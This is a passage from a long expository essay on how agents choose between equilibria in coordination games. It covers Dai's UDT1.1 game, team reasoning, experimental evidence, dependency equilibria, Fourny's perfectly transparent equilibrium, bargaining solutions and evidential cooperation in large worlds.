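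The players may also have different jobs. In an example from the philosophers Colombo and Guala, Ann and Bob are driving home separately and can't reach each other. One has to collect the children from nursery and the other has to buy dinner. Ann's office is near the superstore and Bob's is near the nursery, so it is clearly better for Ann to buy dinner and Bob to collect the children. Someone who reasons "whatever I do, my partner will do" compares only two outcomes, both at the shop or both at the nursery, and each leaves an errand undone. As with Dai's numbered copies, Ann and Bob have to think about a joint plan. Copies running UDT1.1, with their roles as the inputs, could find the best plan without breaking a tie, because there is only one.

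Symmetry doesn't help if the other player reasons differently. An agent that knows its partner will probably choose low does best to choose low too. The other justifications for "high" are meant to cover at least some cases where the players aren't alike.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Harsanyi and Selten supplemented the usual assumptions about rationality with the principle that players choose such an equilibrium whenever one exists. This principle settles the high/low game. It also settles the version in which player 2 gets 20, because it doesn't require the players to be symmetric.

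The principle looks less obvious in a stag hunt. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can go after a hare alone. Robert Aumann gave it these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both-stag and both-hare are equilibria, and both-stag is payoff-dominant. But if the other player hunts the stag with probability p, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 9p, and hunting the hare has an expected payoff of 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. The stag is better only if p is above 7/8, so a player who is 80% sure that the other will hunt the stag should hunt the hare.

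Harsanyi and Selten's second criterion, risk dominance, captures this. In a two-player game with two options each, we take the amount each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A player who deviates alone from both-stag loses 1, and a player who deviates alone from both-hare loses 7. The products are 1 and 49, so both-hare is risk-dominant. In the high/low game, the products are 100 for both-high and 25 for both-low, so both criteria favour both-high.

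The argument from symmetry also needs a stronger correlation in the stag hunt than in the high/low game. Exact copies hunt the stag and get 9 each. But if each player's choice matches the other's with probability q, the expected payoff is 9q for hunting the stag and 7q + 8(1 − q), or 8 − q, for hunting the hare. The stag is better only if q is above 0.8. A faint correlation is enough in the high/low game because both players get nothing if their choices differ, whereas in the stag hunt the hare hunter still gets 8.

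Harsanyi and Selten regarded their payoff-dominance principle as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later dropped it because of Aumann's argument about what players could achieve by talking. In the stag hunt, each player wants the other to hunt the stag, whatever they plan to do themselves. Even a hare hunter gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts the stag. So both would say "I'll hunt the stag" whether or not they meant it, and the statement carries no information about their plans.

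This argument doesn't apply to the high/low game, because a player who means to choose low wants the other to choose low too, and so has no reason to announce "high". The objection to the principle in this game is that it assumes its conclusion. It directs players to the better equilibrium without explaining what reason either could have to expect the other to go there.

### Team reasoning

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden each proposed that players can reason as members of a team. A player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what you'll probably do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and carries out their own part of it. In the high/low game, that combination is both players choosing high. Ann goes to the shop and Bob goes to the nursery by the same reasoning, so the method works even when the players' roles differ, as long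 as both players use it.

Gold and Colman stress that this involves more than caring about the other player. Suppose each player maximises a weighted average of their own payoff and the other's, λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ. In the high/low game xᵢ and xⱼ are equal in every cell, so the payoffs stay the same for any λ, and two perfect altruists face the same circular reasoning as two egoists. Players solve the problem by evaluating whole combinations of actions instead of single actions.

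Like team reasoning, UDT1.1 evaluates combinations of choices, comparing mappings such as AB and BA instead of single letters. A UDT1.1 agent is justified in evaluating the joint result because its own program produces both outputs, while a team reasoner is justified because she identifies with the group. Team reasoning also has the same trouble with ties, since players are supposed to do their part in the best combination and Dai's game has two equally good ones.

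Bacharach allowed for partners who aren't team reasoners. In his theory, each player has some probability ω of thinking in terms of "we", and players who think this way maximise the group's expected payoff, taking ω into account. Gold and Colman point out that this can leave the individual worse off. Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and let the group's payoff be the sum of the players' payoffs. A cooperator and a defector get 3 between them, while two defectors get 2. A team reasoner will therefore cooperate even if ω is 0 and she is certain to end up with nothing.

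Sugden's players avoid such risks by reasoning as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too and that everyone will benefit. In his later work, a shared practice counts as benefiting everyone if it gives each player more than they could guarantee alone. In the high/low game, a player can guarantee an average of 10/3 by choosing high with probability 1/3, and each player gets 5 if both choose low. So a practice of choosing low also qualifies, and this version of the theory no longer singles out high.

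The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should tell people which group, if any, to act as part of, since an individual may see that a group can achieve things she prefers to anything she could achieve alone. But a player benefits from reasoning as part of a team only if the other player does the same, so deciding whether to do so is another coordination problem. Gold and Colman add that players need goals to assess the options, and those goals already belong to either the individual or the team. They conclude that any argument that people ought to identify with a group probably has to be a moral one. They claim only that choosing high is rational if the players identify with the group.

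### Two defences of individual reasoning

Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, criticises team reasoning for letting people act against their own considered preferences, and tries to justify "high" without it. He concedes that he can't do this for "hyperrational" agents, who do nothing to make an act more likely unless it already maximises utility. High maximises utility only if the partner chooses it, so when both agents are hyperrational, neither takes the first step towards it.

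Weirich's rational agents also evaluate their intentions. Suppose I form the intention to choose high before the game, and you foresee this because you know what sort of agent I am. Your best reply is to choose high. Since I know you'll do this, choosing high maximises my utility too, so I have good reason to keep the intention and carry it out. The intention supports itself once I've formed it, even though the value of the act didn't justify it beforehand. Weirich compares it to an athlete's belief that she will win, when that belief gives her enough confidence to win.

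A partner who foresaw an intention to choose low would choose low too, so the player would again have no reason to switch. But a player who knows that the partner will foresee either intention can compare the two, and intending high leads to 10 while intending low leads to 5. The game then becomes one person's decision, which the other follows.

The weak point is the foresight. Weirich openly assumes that the agents know certain things about each other, without explaining how they came to know them. If you can't tell what I intend, my intention gives you no reason to do anything, and the reasoning is circular again. If you predict my intention from my rationality, we need to have shown already that rational agents intend high. The argument works best when everyone knows that one particular player tends to take the lead. It wouldn't help two strangers with equally good options, because you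 could know that I'll form an intention without knowing which one.

Colombo and Guala propose another kind of reasoning, which they call belief-less. Each player reasons, "My goal is to maximise my payoff and yours is to maximise yours. The best way to achieve both goals is for both of us to choose high. Therefore I choose high, and you choose high." The premises include no claim about what either player believes about the other, and neither player has to adopt the goals of a team.

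They defend leaving out these beliefs on the principle that a decision should take account of all the relevant information and only that. In the high/low game, reasoning about what you think I think doesn't settle what to choose, so they count it as irrelevant. The payoffs, by contrast, identify one best combination. A player concludes from this reasoning that the other will choose high, rather than assuming it from the start.

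However, I can carry out only my half of the best combination, and whether that half is a good means to my goal depends on what you do, even though higher-order beliefs may not reveal your choice. If I have good evidence that you'll choose low, perhaps because you always have, then ignoring it and choosing high gets me 0 instead of 5. So the principle justifies setting beliefs aside only when the players have no useful evidence about each other. Even then, someone who insists on best replies could answer that the players should suspend judgment about what to do.

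Colombo and Guala restrict their method to games in which one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the other outcomes. Without such an equilibrium, the premise about "the best way" to achieve both goals is false. For example, if the 5s in the high/low table were 10s, the two equilibria would be equally good and the argument would fail at that premise.

### What people do

Experiments can help to show which kind of reasoning people use, though not which of these arguments is sound. The high/low game can't distinguish between the accounts because they all predict the same choice. The main rival to team reasoning is cognitive hierarchy theory, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. In one version, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players give the best reply to level 0, and so on. In the high/low game, a level-1 player expects a payoff of 5 from high and 2.5 from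 low, so chooses high, and players at higher levels also choose high.

Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, separated the two explanations with a game suggested by the economist Herbert Gintis. Each of two players picks a whole number from 1 to 10. If they pick the same number, each wins that amount. If they don't, each loses the larger of the two numbers. The best combination for the pair is 10 and 10. But against a partner who picks at random, a player who chooses k expects

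(−k²/2 + 5k/2 − 55)/10.

This comes to −5.2 for 2 or 3 and −8 for 10, so a level-1 player should choose 2 or 3.

At the University of Amsterdam, 44 people played this game with a human partner. They also played a version in which a computer picked the partner's number at random, but the partner still received the payoff.

| Choice | Human partner chooses | Computer chooses for partner |
|---|---|---|
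| 10 | 64% | 14% |
| 2 or 3 | 7% | 11% |

People clearly didn't treat a human partner as a random device, since 68% of them changed their number between the two conditions. They also weren't good at replying to random choices, because the most common number in the computer condition was 1, which is worse than 2. The small number of people who chose 2 or 3 with a human partner is therefore weaker evidence than the difference between the two columns.

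Bardsley and Ule then made the best number harder to find. They kept the penalties but changed the prizes, so that players had to do arithmetic to see that the best match was on 7, 8 or 5, depending on the version. If people expected their partners to get this wrong, they might choose low numbers instead. Samples of 30, 28 and 32 people played the three versions, and 46%, 50% and 50% chose the best number. Another 7%, 4% and 25% chose the low numbers that would be best against a partner who picked at random.

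This time, when the computer chose for a partner, it picked the best number for the pair. Of the 35 people who gave different answers in the two conditions, 26 chose a lower number when the partner was free to choose, so some people evidently guarded against an unpredictable human. But across the three versions, 83% of those who picked the best number with the computer also picked it with a person.

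Earlier results were more mixed. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reported two experiments on coordination. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported a version of cognitive hierarchy theory. According to Bardsley and Ule, when three options paid 10 and a fourth paid 9, the most common choice in the 2010 study was the 9. Players gave up a little money for an option they could both identify, much as the agents trained with other-play chose the odd lever.

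Colman, Pulford and Rose used five games with three options for each player. Each game had a single Nash equilibrium and a different outcome that was better for both players than any other. In all five, most people chose the action that led to the better outcome. Butler tested Bacharach's theory in more detail, with 25 assorted two-option games and then with 20 prisoner's dilemmas and 20 games of Chicken. The choices were broadly consistent with team reasoning, but the proportion of people who made them didn't follow the values of ω that Butler calculated from the payoffs.

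These experiments are evidence against the idea that people reach good outcomes by choosing the best reply to a partner they imagine picking at random. They are weaker evidence for team reasoning in particular. Someone who picks 10 in Bardsley and Ule's game may be reasoning as part of a team, but she may also expect others to think as she does, or she may simply find the best combination and do her part in it, as in belief-less reasoning.

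### Practice rounds

Taylor looked for a rule that each player could follow alone and that would still lead the group to a good outcome. Her rule uses practice rounds before the round that counts. It applies to any game where all players receive the same payoff and each has a finite number of actions.

In the first round, everyone acts at random. Before each later round, a shared random number picks one player, and everyone else repeats their last action. Let U be the payoff in the last round and u_min the lowest payoff possible. The chosen player draws a new action at random with probability

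exp(−α(U − u_min)),

and otherwise repeats the old one. The number α is positive and sets how strongly good payoffs discourage change. After the worst payoff, the chosen player always draws again. After a good one, they rarely do.

Nobody in this process works out a joint plan or predicts anyone else. One might therefore expect the players to get stuck at both-low, where anyone who switches alone brings the payoff down from 5 to 0. Taylor proved that in the long run they spend almost all their time at the best outcome if α is large enough. The probability of finding them in a given combination of actions a approaches

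P(a) = exp(αU(a)) / Σ_b exp(αU(b)),

where the sum runs over all combinations b.

The proof compares how often play moves in each direction between two combinations, a and b, that differ in one player's action. The chance of being at a is proportional to exp(αU(a)), and the chance of leaving it for b is proportional to exp(−αU(a)). These cancel, so the frequency of moves from a to b doesn't depend on U(a). By the same calculation, moves from b to a are equally frequent, so the distribution stays the same from one round to the next. Since the players can get from any combination to any other, and sometimes stay put, the process settles into this distribution from any starting point.

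For the high/low game with α = 1, the four combinations have these weights:

| Combination | Payoff | Weight | Long-run probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 10 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 | 99.3% |
| Both low | 5 | e⁵ ≈ 148 | 0.7% |
| Each mismatch | 0 | 1 | under 0.01% |

The players sometimes leave both-low, because they can still make a new draw after a payoff of 5. After a mismatch, they are equally likely to move to both-high or return to both-low. But they leave both-high about 150 times less often than both-low, so they spend most of their time there.

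If both-low also has a payoff of 10, the two matches have equal weight, and each has a long-run probability of almost exactly 1/2. The expected payoff is still close to 10, so Taylor's theorem holds, but the theorem doesn't favour either match. The players keep whichever match they reach first for about 88,000 rounds on average before they reach the other. After a few hundred rounds, one could predict their next choice with near certainty from their last one, but the payoffs would not help.

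Taylor suggests that the practice rounds could be real games from the players' past. They could also be a series of similar one-shot games between agents with more and more computing power, each able to simulate the earlier games. If two agents simulate the rounds separately, with their own random numbers, they will nearly always both arrive at "high" in the original game. In the tied game, each agent's simulation will settle on an optimum, but half the time the two optima will differ. To coordinate reliably there, the players need the same history, or at least the same random numbers.

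The process can also be very slow. With α = 1, players who start at both-low in the original game take about 600 rounds on average to reach both-high. With α = 2, they end up at both-high more than 99.99% of the time, but getting there from both-low takes about 88,000 rounds, because a large α keeps players at mediocre outcomes as well as at the best one. When a reader pointed out that so little exploration would make the method hard to use, Taylor replied that she was trying to solve the theoretical problem, not proposing a practical algorithm.

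A more serious limit appears when the players' payoffs differ. The natural extension is for each player to switch more often when their own payoff is low. Taylor notes that in the prisoner's dilemma this leads to mutual defection. With the payoffs used earlier, a lone cooperator gets 0 and draws again whenever chosen, while the defector gets 3 and rarely draws again. So a mismatch usually turns into mutual defection. In the long run, mutual defection is e^(2α) times as likely as mutual cooperation. For α = 3, the players both defect about 91% of the time and both cooperate about 0.2% of the time, although two exact copies would cooperate at once.

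## When the players prefer different equilibria

The numbered copies in Dai's game wanted the same thing, so they could use dictionary order to choose between AB and BA. In the 2010 discussion of that game, Dai posed a harder version in which two agents who differ only in their preferences each choose C or D without communicating.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

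Each agent cares only about its own payoff. The two still have to choose differently to get anything, but now the one that takes D gets 5 and the one that takes C gets 4. The pure Nash equilibria are (C, D) and (D, C), with player 1's choice written first. Player 1 prefers (D, C) and player 2 prefers (C, D). Dai assumed that each agent knows the other's source code and that neither can randomise.

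### Why the earlier remedies fail

A UDT1.1 agent looks for the best joint plan and does its own part. If each agent ranks the plans by its own payoff, neither faces a tie. Player 1 picks (D, C) and Player 2 picks (C, D). Each plan assigns D to the player who picked it, so both play D and get nothing.

Choosing one output at a time leads to the same result. Suppose each agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability m, whatever it chooses. Then C is worth 4(1 − m) and D is worth 5(1 − m), so D is better unless m = 1. Dai compared his game with the prisoner's dilemma and asked for one kind of reasoning that handles both. Assuming that the choices are certain to match works in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, but in Dai's game it makes both options worth 0.

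Nesov's idea of slightly tilting the agent's beliefs also requires a larger tilt here than in the original game, where any tilt towards one outcome was enough. If the agent thinks the other is equally likely to choose C or D, C is worth 2 and D is worth 2.5. It gives way and takes C only if it thinks the other will take D with probability above 5/9, which is about 5.6 percentage points above even odds.

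Dai could see no "principled" way for these agents to decide between the two good outcomes, so he thought that if they reach either one, it must be through some "jumbles of wires" consideration. The phrase came from Nesov, who had argued in an earlier discussion of blackmail that one should study how particular programs work inside, including their half-finished computations, instead of payoff matrices. Dai found this plausible for his game but asked what the reasoning would be.

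Nesov had no worked example, and he withdrew part of his earlier comment. He had assumed that one program can control another only if the second is defined in terms of the first, but an agent may discover dependencies that nobody wrote in. He expected any real examples to be hard to follow, although he thought there might be a simple proof that the decisions were correct.

A rule that uses the wires is easy to invent. Since each agent knows both programs, both could follow the rule "the agent whose source code comes first in alphabetical order takes D". Agents with different preferences can't have the same source code, so the rule always picks one of them. But the result depends on how somebody happened to write the preferences down, and the reverse rule works just as well. Each agent prefers the rule that gives it the 5. If each follows the rule it prefers, both take D again, and if an agent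 could visibly commit to D first, each would have a reason to try to commit before the other.

Another remedy is to give the agents a common goal. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* restricts its solution to players with the same utility function, and notes that this excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Dai's agents both maximise the sum of their payoffs. Both good outcomes are then worth 9, so dictionary order can choose (C, D). But the players can still disagree about how to weight the payoffs. Player 1 might ask why the weights should be equal, since slightly more weight on its own payoff would make the sum favour (D, C).

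### Private coins and a shared coin

If we drop Dai's ban on randomising, the agents have some new options.

Suppose player 2 takes D with probability q. Player 1 expects 4q from C and 5(1 − q) from D, and these are equal when q = 5/9. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed Nash equilibrium both players take D with probability 5/9, and each expects 20/9, or about 2.22. This is less than the 4 that a player gets by giving way in a pure equilibrium.

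A superrational player assumes instead that the other will use the same probability. If both take D with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), and each then averages 4.5. The expected payoff is therefore 9p(1 − p), which peaks at 2.25 when p = 1/2. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, since a player who treated the other's strategy as fixed at 1/2 would switch to D and expect 2.5. Superrationality gains only about 0.03 over the mixed equilibrium, because it has both players use the same probability when they score only if their choices differ.

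With a public fair coin, the players can agree that player 1 takes D on heads and player 2 takes D on tails. They then never fail to coordinate, and each has an expected payoff of 4.5.

| Method | Chance of success | Payoff to each | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 49% | 2.22 | The other's probabilities are fixed |
| Best common mixed strategy | 50% | 2.25 | The other uses the same probability |
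| Shared fair coin | 100% | 4.50 | Both see the coin and read it the same way |

Nobody has to enforce the result of the toss. A player who should take C gets 4 by doing so and 0 by taking D, so following the coin is a correlated equilibrium. But so is following a coin with any bias, and player 1 would prefer one that lands heads more often. If they settle on a fair coin, they still have to decide which side favours which player. Before the toss each expects 4.5 under either reading, so neither prefers one to the other, but they can coordinate on a reading only if they already share a convention for it.

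*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) develops the general theory of common mixed strategies and proves that every symmetric game has at least one that is best. In Dai's original game, that strategy is the private coin toss.

Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma is an example with many players. Each of n people may send a letter to an umpire, and if exactly one letter arrives, its sender wins $1,000,000. Everyone wants to be that sender. If each person independently sends a letter with probability p, each one's chance of winning is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest at p = 1/n. With 20 people using this probability, exactly one letter arrives about 38% of the time, and each person's expected winnings are about $18,900. If a public draw chose the sender, each person's expected winnings would be $50,000.

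The method breaks down in a game that differs from Dai's in little but its labels. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that the Battle of the Sexes has no superrational solution:

| | Box | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Box** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If each player goes to the boxing with probability p, player 1 expects 2p² + (1 − p)² and player 2 expects p² + 2(1 − p)². Tohmé and Viglizzo give 1/3 and 2/3 as the values of p that maximise these payoffs, but these values minimise them, since both curves bend upwards. Their conclusion still holds, because player 1's payoff is highest at p = 1 and player 2's at p = 0, so no value of p is best for both.

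Yet swapping the names of player 2's options in Dai's game gives a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 4 and 5. A superrational player therefore has an answer under one set of names but not the other, because whether two players are "doing the same thing" depends on how they describe what they do. Describing the options by their role fixes this. If both players go to *their own favourite* with probability p, each expects 3p(1 − p) in the table above, and p = 1/2 is best again.

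### Dependency equilibria

So far the players' choices have been independent, identical or tied to a public signal. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, allow any pattern of dependence. They start with a joint probability distribution p over the players' actions, which represents what the players believe. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every player i, every action a that the player takes with positive probability and every alternative b,

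E(uᵢ | a) ≥ E(uᵢ | b).

Each side is an expected payoff conditional on the player's own action. When a player considers b instead of a, their beliefs about the other players may change too. In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player who considers disobeying their signal still expects the others to follow theirs. The dependency condition is close to evidential decision theory, although Spohn and colleagues don't think one has to accept that theory to use the condition.

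One reply to the charge of magical thinking explains the correlation causally. Two criminals in separate cells can't influence each other's choices now, but over a long career together each shaped how the other thinks. Those habits of mind are a common cause of both choices, so the choices can be correlated although neither affects the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0 to 3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria, and there is another for every probability of cooperation x between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium for x, the other player cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if you cooperate and x/2 if you defect. Cooperating is worth 2(1 + x)/2, and defecting is worth 3x/2 + (1 − x/2). Both equal 1 + x, so neither choice is better.

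The definition needs an extra clause for actions of probability zero, because a payoff conditional on something that never happens is undefined. Spohn and colleagues treat the distribution as the limit of a sequence of distributions that give every action positive probability, and apply the condition to the limits of the conditional payoffs.

They illustrate what this permits with a small ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $4 and the other accepts or rejects. The proposer can either keep $3 or offer an even split. The only Nash equilibrium in their version is the unequal division, which the other player accepts. But the even split is also a dependency equilibrium. In it, the proposer never makes the unequal offer, and in the limit believes that the other player would probably reject it. A 1/3 chance of rejection is enough, since the unequal offer then has an expected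 value of $2, the same as the even split. In a game with more possible divisions, every division would be a dependency equilibrium.

The same abundance of equilibria appears in the simplest matching game, where two players each get 1 if both go left or both go right. Suppose a distribution puts probability w on both-left and 1 − w on both-right. Given that I go either way, you certainly go the same way, so I get 1. Every value of w therefore qualifies, which gives a continuum of equilibria instead of two pure Nash equilibria. The payoffs give no reason to favour one mixture over another.

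If both-left pays 2 and both-right pays 1, the mixtures no longer qualify, because they give positive probability to going right, which is worth less than going left. Some bad patterns still qualify. For example, if each player is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do, both actions are worth 0 and neither player can gain by switching.

Dai's 4/5 game has both kinds of solution. Here are four distributions, with the value of each action conditional on taking it. The values are the same for both players.

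| Distribution | (C, C) | (C, D) | (D, C) | (D, D) | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 16/81 | 20/81 | 20/81 | 25/81 | 20/9 | 20/9 |
| Correlated, with some failures | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4 | 4 |
| Fair shared coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Certain match | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a player who takes C always gets 4, because the other player always takes D. A player who takes D succeeds with probability (4/9)/(5/9) = 4/5, for an expected payoff of 5 × 4/5 = 4. Both actions are equally good, so the distribution qualifies. The certain match also qualifies, which means the belief that made UDT1 fail in Dai's original analysis is stable by this standard.

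The fair shared coin fails the test. Taking D indicates that the coin came down in the player's favour, so a player gets 5 conditional on D and only 4 conditional on C, yet each takes C half the time. It can still be reasonable to follow a coin one has seen. Once both players know that it landed tails, taking D would no longer be evidence of heads, and the distribution they now face puts all its probability on (C, D). That distribution is a dependency equilibrium, because player 1 gets 4 from C and can believe that if it took D, player 2 would take D too.

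One formula gives all the symmetric solutions in which the players expect more than 0. For any v above 0 and up to 4, each good outcome has probability v/9, (C, C) has probability (4 − v)/9 and (D, D) has probability (5 − v)/9. Both actions are then worth v to both players. If the players expect exactly 0, any split between (C, C) and (D, D) is a solution. A player who uses both actions in a dependency equilibrium can't expect more than 4, because the two actions must be worth the same and C never pays more than 4.

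The best symmetric solution therefore treats the players equally by wasting value. It gives each of them an expected 4, while in (C, D) player 1 gets the same 4 and player 2 gets 5. The one in nine chance of a joint failure removes player 2's advantage without benefiting player 1. A shared coin would give each player 0.5 more.

Spohn and colleagues prove that a pure outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium. They value this result because it means individually rational players can reach good outcomes such as mutual cooperation. They acknowledge that it doesn't settle which of those outcomes to choose, and that selection looks "still more pressing" for their concept than for Nash's. Picking only Pareto-optimal equilibria would settle the prisoner's dilemma and the high/low game, but in Dai's game it leaves both (C, D) and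 (D, C).

### Superrationality for players in different positions

Fourny tries to get a single answer from a different generalisation. Hofstadter's players assume that they will all make the same choice, which makes sense only if the game is symmetric. Fourny assumes instead that the players would be rational and would predict each other correctly whatever they did. An outcome can then be the solution only if the players would still aim for it if they knew it was coming.

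Fourny's *Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* is the single outcome, if there is one, that survives repeated rounds of elimination. In each round, each of a player's strategies has a worst payoff for that player among the outcomes that remain. The highest of these worst payoffs is what the player can guarantee. The round removes every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee. The next round recalculates the guarantees, ignoring strategies with no remaining outcomes.

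In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can initially guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where one player gets 0. Cooperating now always yields 2, so each player can guarantee 2, which rules out mutual defection. Only mutual cooperation remains, and the argument does not use the game's symmetry.

It can therefore handle a game such as this one of Fourny's:

| | A | B | C |
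|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 with F, and the column player can guarantee 3 with C. Only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least that much. In the second round, D leads only to 6 for the row player, while F may lead to 5, so the row player can now guarantee 6. The column player can now guarantee 8, because A leads only to 8. Only the outcome (6, 8) remains, and it is better for both players than the game's pure Nash equilibrium, (5, 6).

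Fourny proves that this equilibrium, if it exists, is unique and Pareto-optimal. The uniqueness proof requires that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. As long as at least two outcomes remain, some player has more than one strategy left. That player's guarantee is the highest of the worst payoffs of their remaining strategies. Without ties, it is strictly higher than the worst payoff of another strategy, so the outcome with that lower payoff disappears in the next round. The process therefore can't stop while two or more outcomes remain, but it can remove them all, in which case the game has no solution.

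This happens in Dai's game. Its two failures are tied at 0, so we first have to break the ties by adding a little noise, as Fourny suggests. Suppose (C, C) now pays each player 0.1. Each can guarantee 0.1 by taking C, which removes (D, D) because it pays only 0. D then leads only to 5, so each player's guarantee rises to 5. No outcome gives both players 5, so none survives.

If (D, D) is the slightly better failure, (C, C) is removed first. C then guarantees 4, which removes (D, D). D again leads only to 5, which removes both good outcomes. If the players rank the failures differently, both failures are removed in the first round and both good outcomes in the second. Every outcome is therefore removed, however the ties are broken.

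On Fourny's assumptions, a player who foresees getting 4 must think that switching to D would have brought 5, since the only other outcome of D has already been eliminated. Each player can make this argument about the outcome that favours the other. The method finds a unique answer in many games where the players disagree, including the one above, but not when their claims are exactly balanced.

Fourny also proposes the equilibrium as a basis for real agreements. People who see that their usual reasoning leads them to a bad outcome could sign a contract to act as if they were perfectly predictable. Such a contract would not help Dai's agents, who would have to bargain over which of them takes D.

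### Bargaining solutions as selection rules

Bargaining theory studies this kind of conflict. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs the players could reach together and a disagreement point, which is what they get if they don't agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the reachable outcomes.

Two rules are especially well known. If dᵢ is player i's payoff at the disagreement point, the Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains,

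(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Both rules treat players in identical positions alike, and neither depends on the units used to measure each player's utility.

In Dai's game, suppose the players can use a shared random signal and get 0 if they disagree. If they play (D, C) with probability t and (C, D) otherwise, player 1 expects 4 + t and player 2 expects 5 − t. The Nash product, (4 + t)(5 − t), is highest at t = 1/2, which amounts to flipping a fair coin. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also recommends this. Without a shared signal, the Nash product is 20 at either pure equilibrium and lower if either player randomises privately, so the Nash rule leaves the two equilibria tied.

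The two rules give different results when the players' positions differ. Suppose that player 1 gets 10 instead of 5 in (D, C), with every other payoff unchanged. Player 1 now expects 4 + 6t, and player 2 still expects 5 − t. A third rule, which makes the players' gains equal, serves as a comparison.

| Rule | Probability of (D, C) | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3/4 | 8.5 | 4.25 |
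| Equal gains | 1/7 | 4.86 | 4.86 |

The Nash rule always selects player 1's favourite outcome, because player 1 gains a lot from it and player 2 loses little. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player 85% of the most they could get. The equal-gains rule makes sense only if the players' utilities are on a common scale, which the other two rules don't require.

One can defend each rule by its axioms. Under Nash's rule, removing unchosen options doesn't change the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this condition with one that roughly requires that a player not lose when the options change in that player's favour. Both conditions sound reasonable, but no rule can satisfy both along with the other axioms the two rules share.

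Suppose that the players can't discuss which rule to use. They see a public random number between 0 and 1, and each does their part in (D, C) if the number is below the probability that their own rule recommends. If one uses Nash and the other uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, they follow different plans whenever the number is above 3/4, and both get 0. Their expected payoffs are 7.5 and 3. Choosing a rule is now a game of its own:

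| | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 10, 4 | 7.5, 3 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 7.5, 3 | 8.5, 4.25 |

Both players do best to use the same rule, but player 1 prefers Nash's and player 2 prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so this is another Battle of the Sexes. They lose less by failing to match than in the original game, because the rules agree three-quarters of the time, but the payoffs again don't determine which equilibrium to choose.

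Players who agree on the rule may still differ over the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they get if they fail to reach a deal. Both payoffs could be 0, or they could be those of the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives player 1 20/7 and player 2 20/9 in the modified game. Player 2 would prefer to use the mixed equilibrium, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then recommends (D, C) with probability 0.7 instead of 0.75.

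A participant in the discussion of *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* expects such problems to grow as minds become less alike, because agents that share few concepts will find it harder to agree on what is fair, or on a solution that still works in new situations. In this participant's view, intelligence alone won't remove the difficulty. Another participant replies that agents can assign probabilities to whatever they are unsure of. That would help a player estimate which rule the other will use, but it wouldn't make the two players' guesses agree.

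### Cooperation across a large universe

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies the selection problem for a vast number of distant agents. A large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason much as humans do but live too far apart for any signal to pass between them. They may have different goals, and some may care about what happens in other agents' regions as well as their own. If each goal has diminishing returns in each region, they would all do better if each pursued a mixture of everyone's goals.

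No one can propose or enforce such a deal. But an agent that takes part has evidence that similar agents elsewhere do too, as in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. This is called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. As in Dai's game, the agents need to do more than agree to cooperate, because they must also settle on a mixture of goals to pursue. Many mixtures would be better for everyone than no cooperation, and agents with different values rank them differently.

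Caspar Oesterheld, who developed the idea in 2017, suggested that each agent maximise the sum of everyone's utility functions, after putting them on a common scale. Treutlein proves that the agents can reach a Pareto-optimal result only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. If two agents use different weights, they trade off the same two goals at different rates, and they could advance both goals further by dividing the work differently.

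Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome by a bargaining solution and let the weights follow from it, rather than fix the weights with a scaling method. A scaling method such as setting the variance of every utility function to 1 can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated, so they would have no reason to join. He favours the Nash bargaining solution because agents who can't communicate might expect each other to settle on a rule with plausible axioms.

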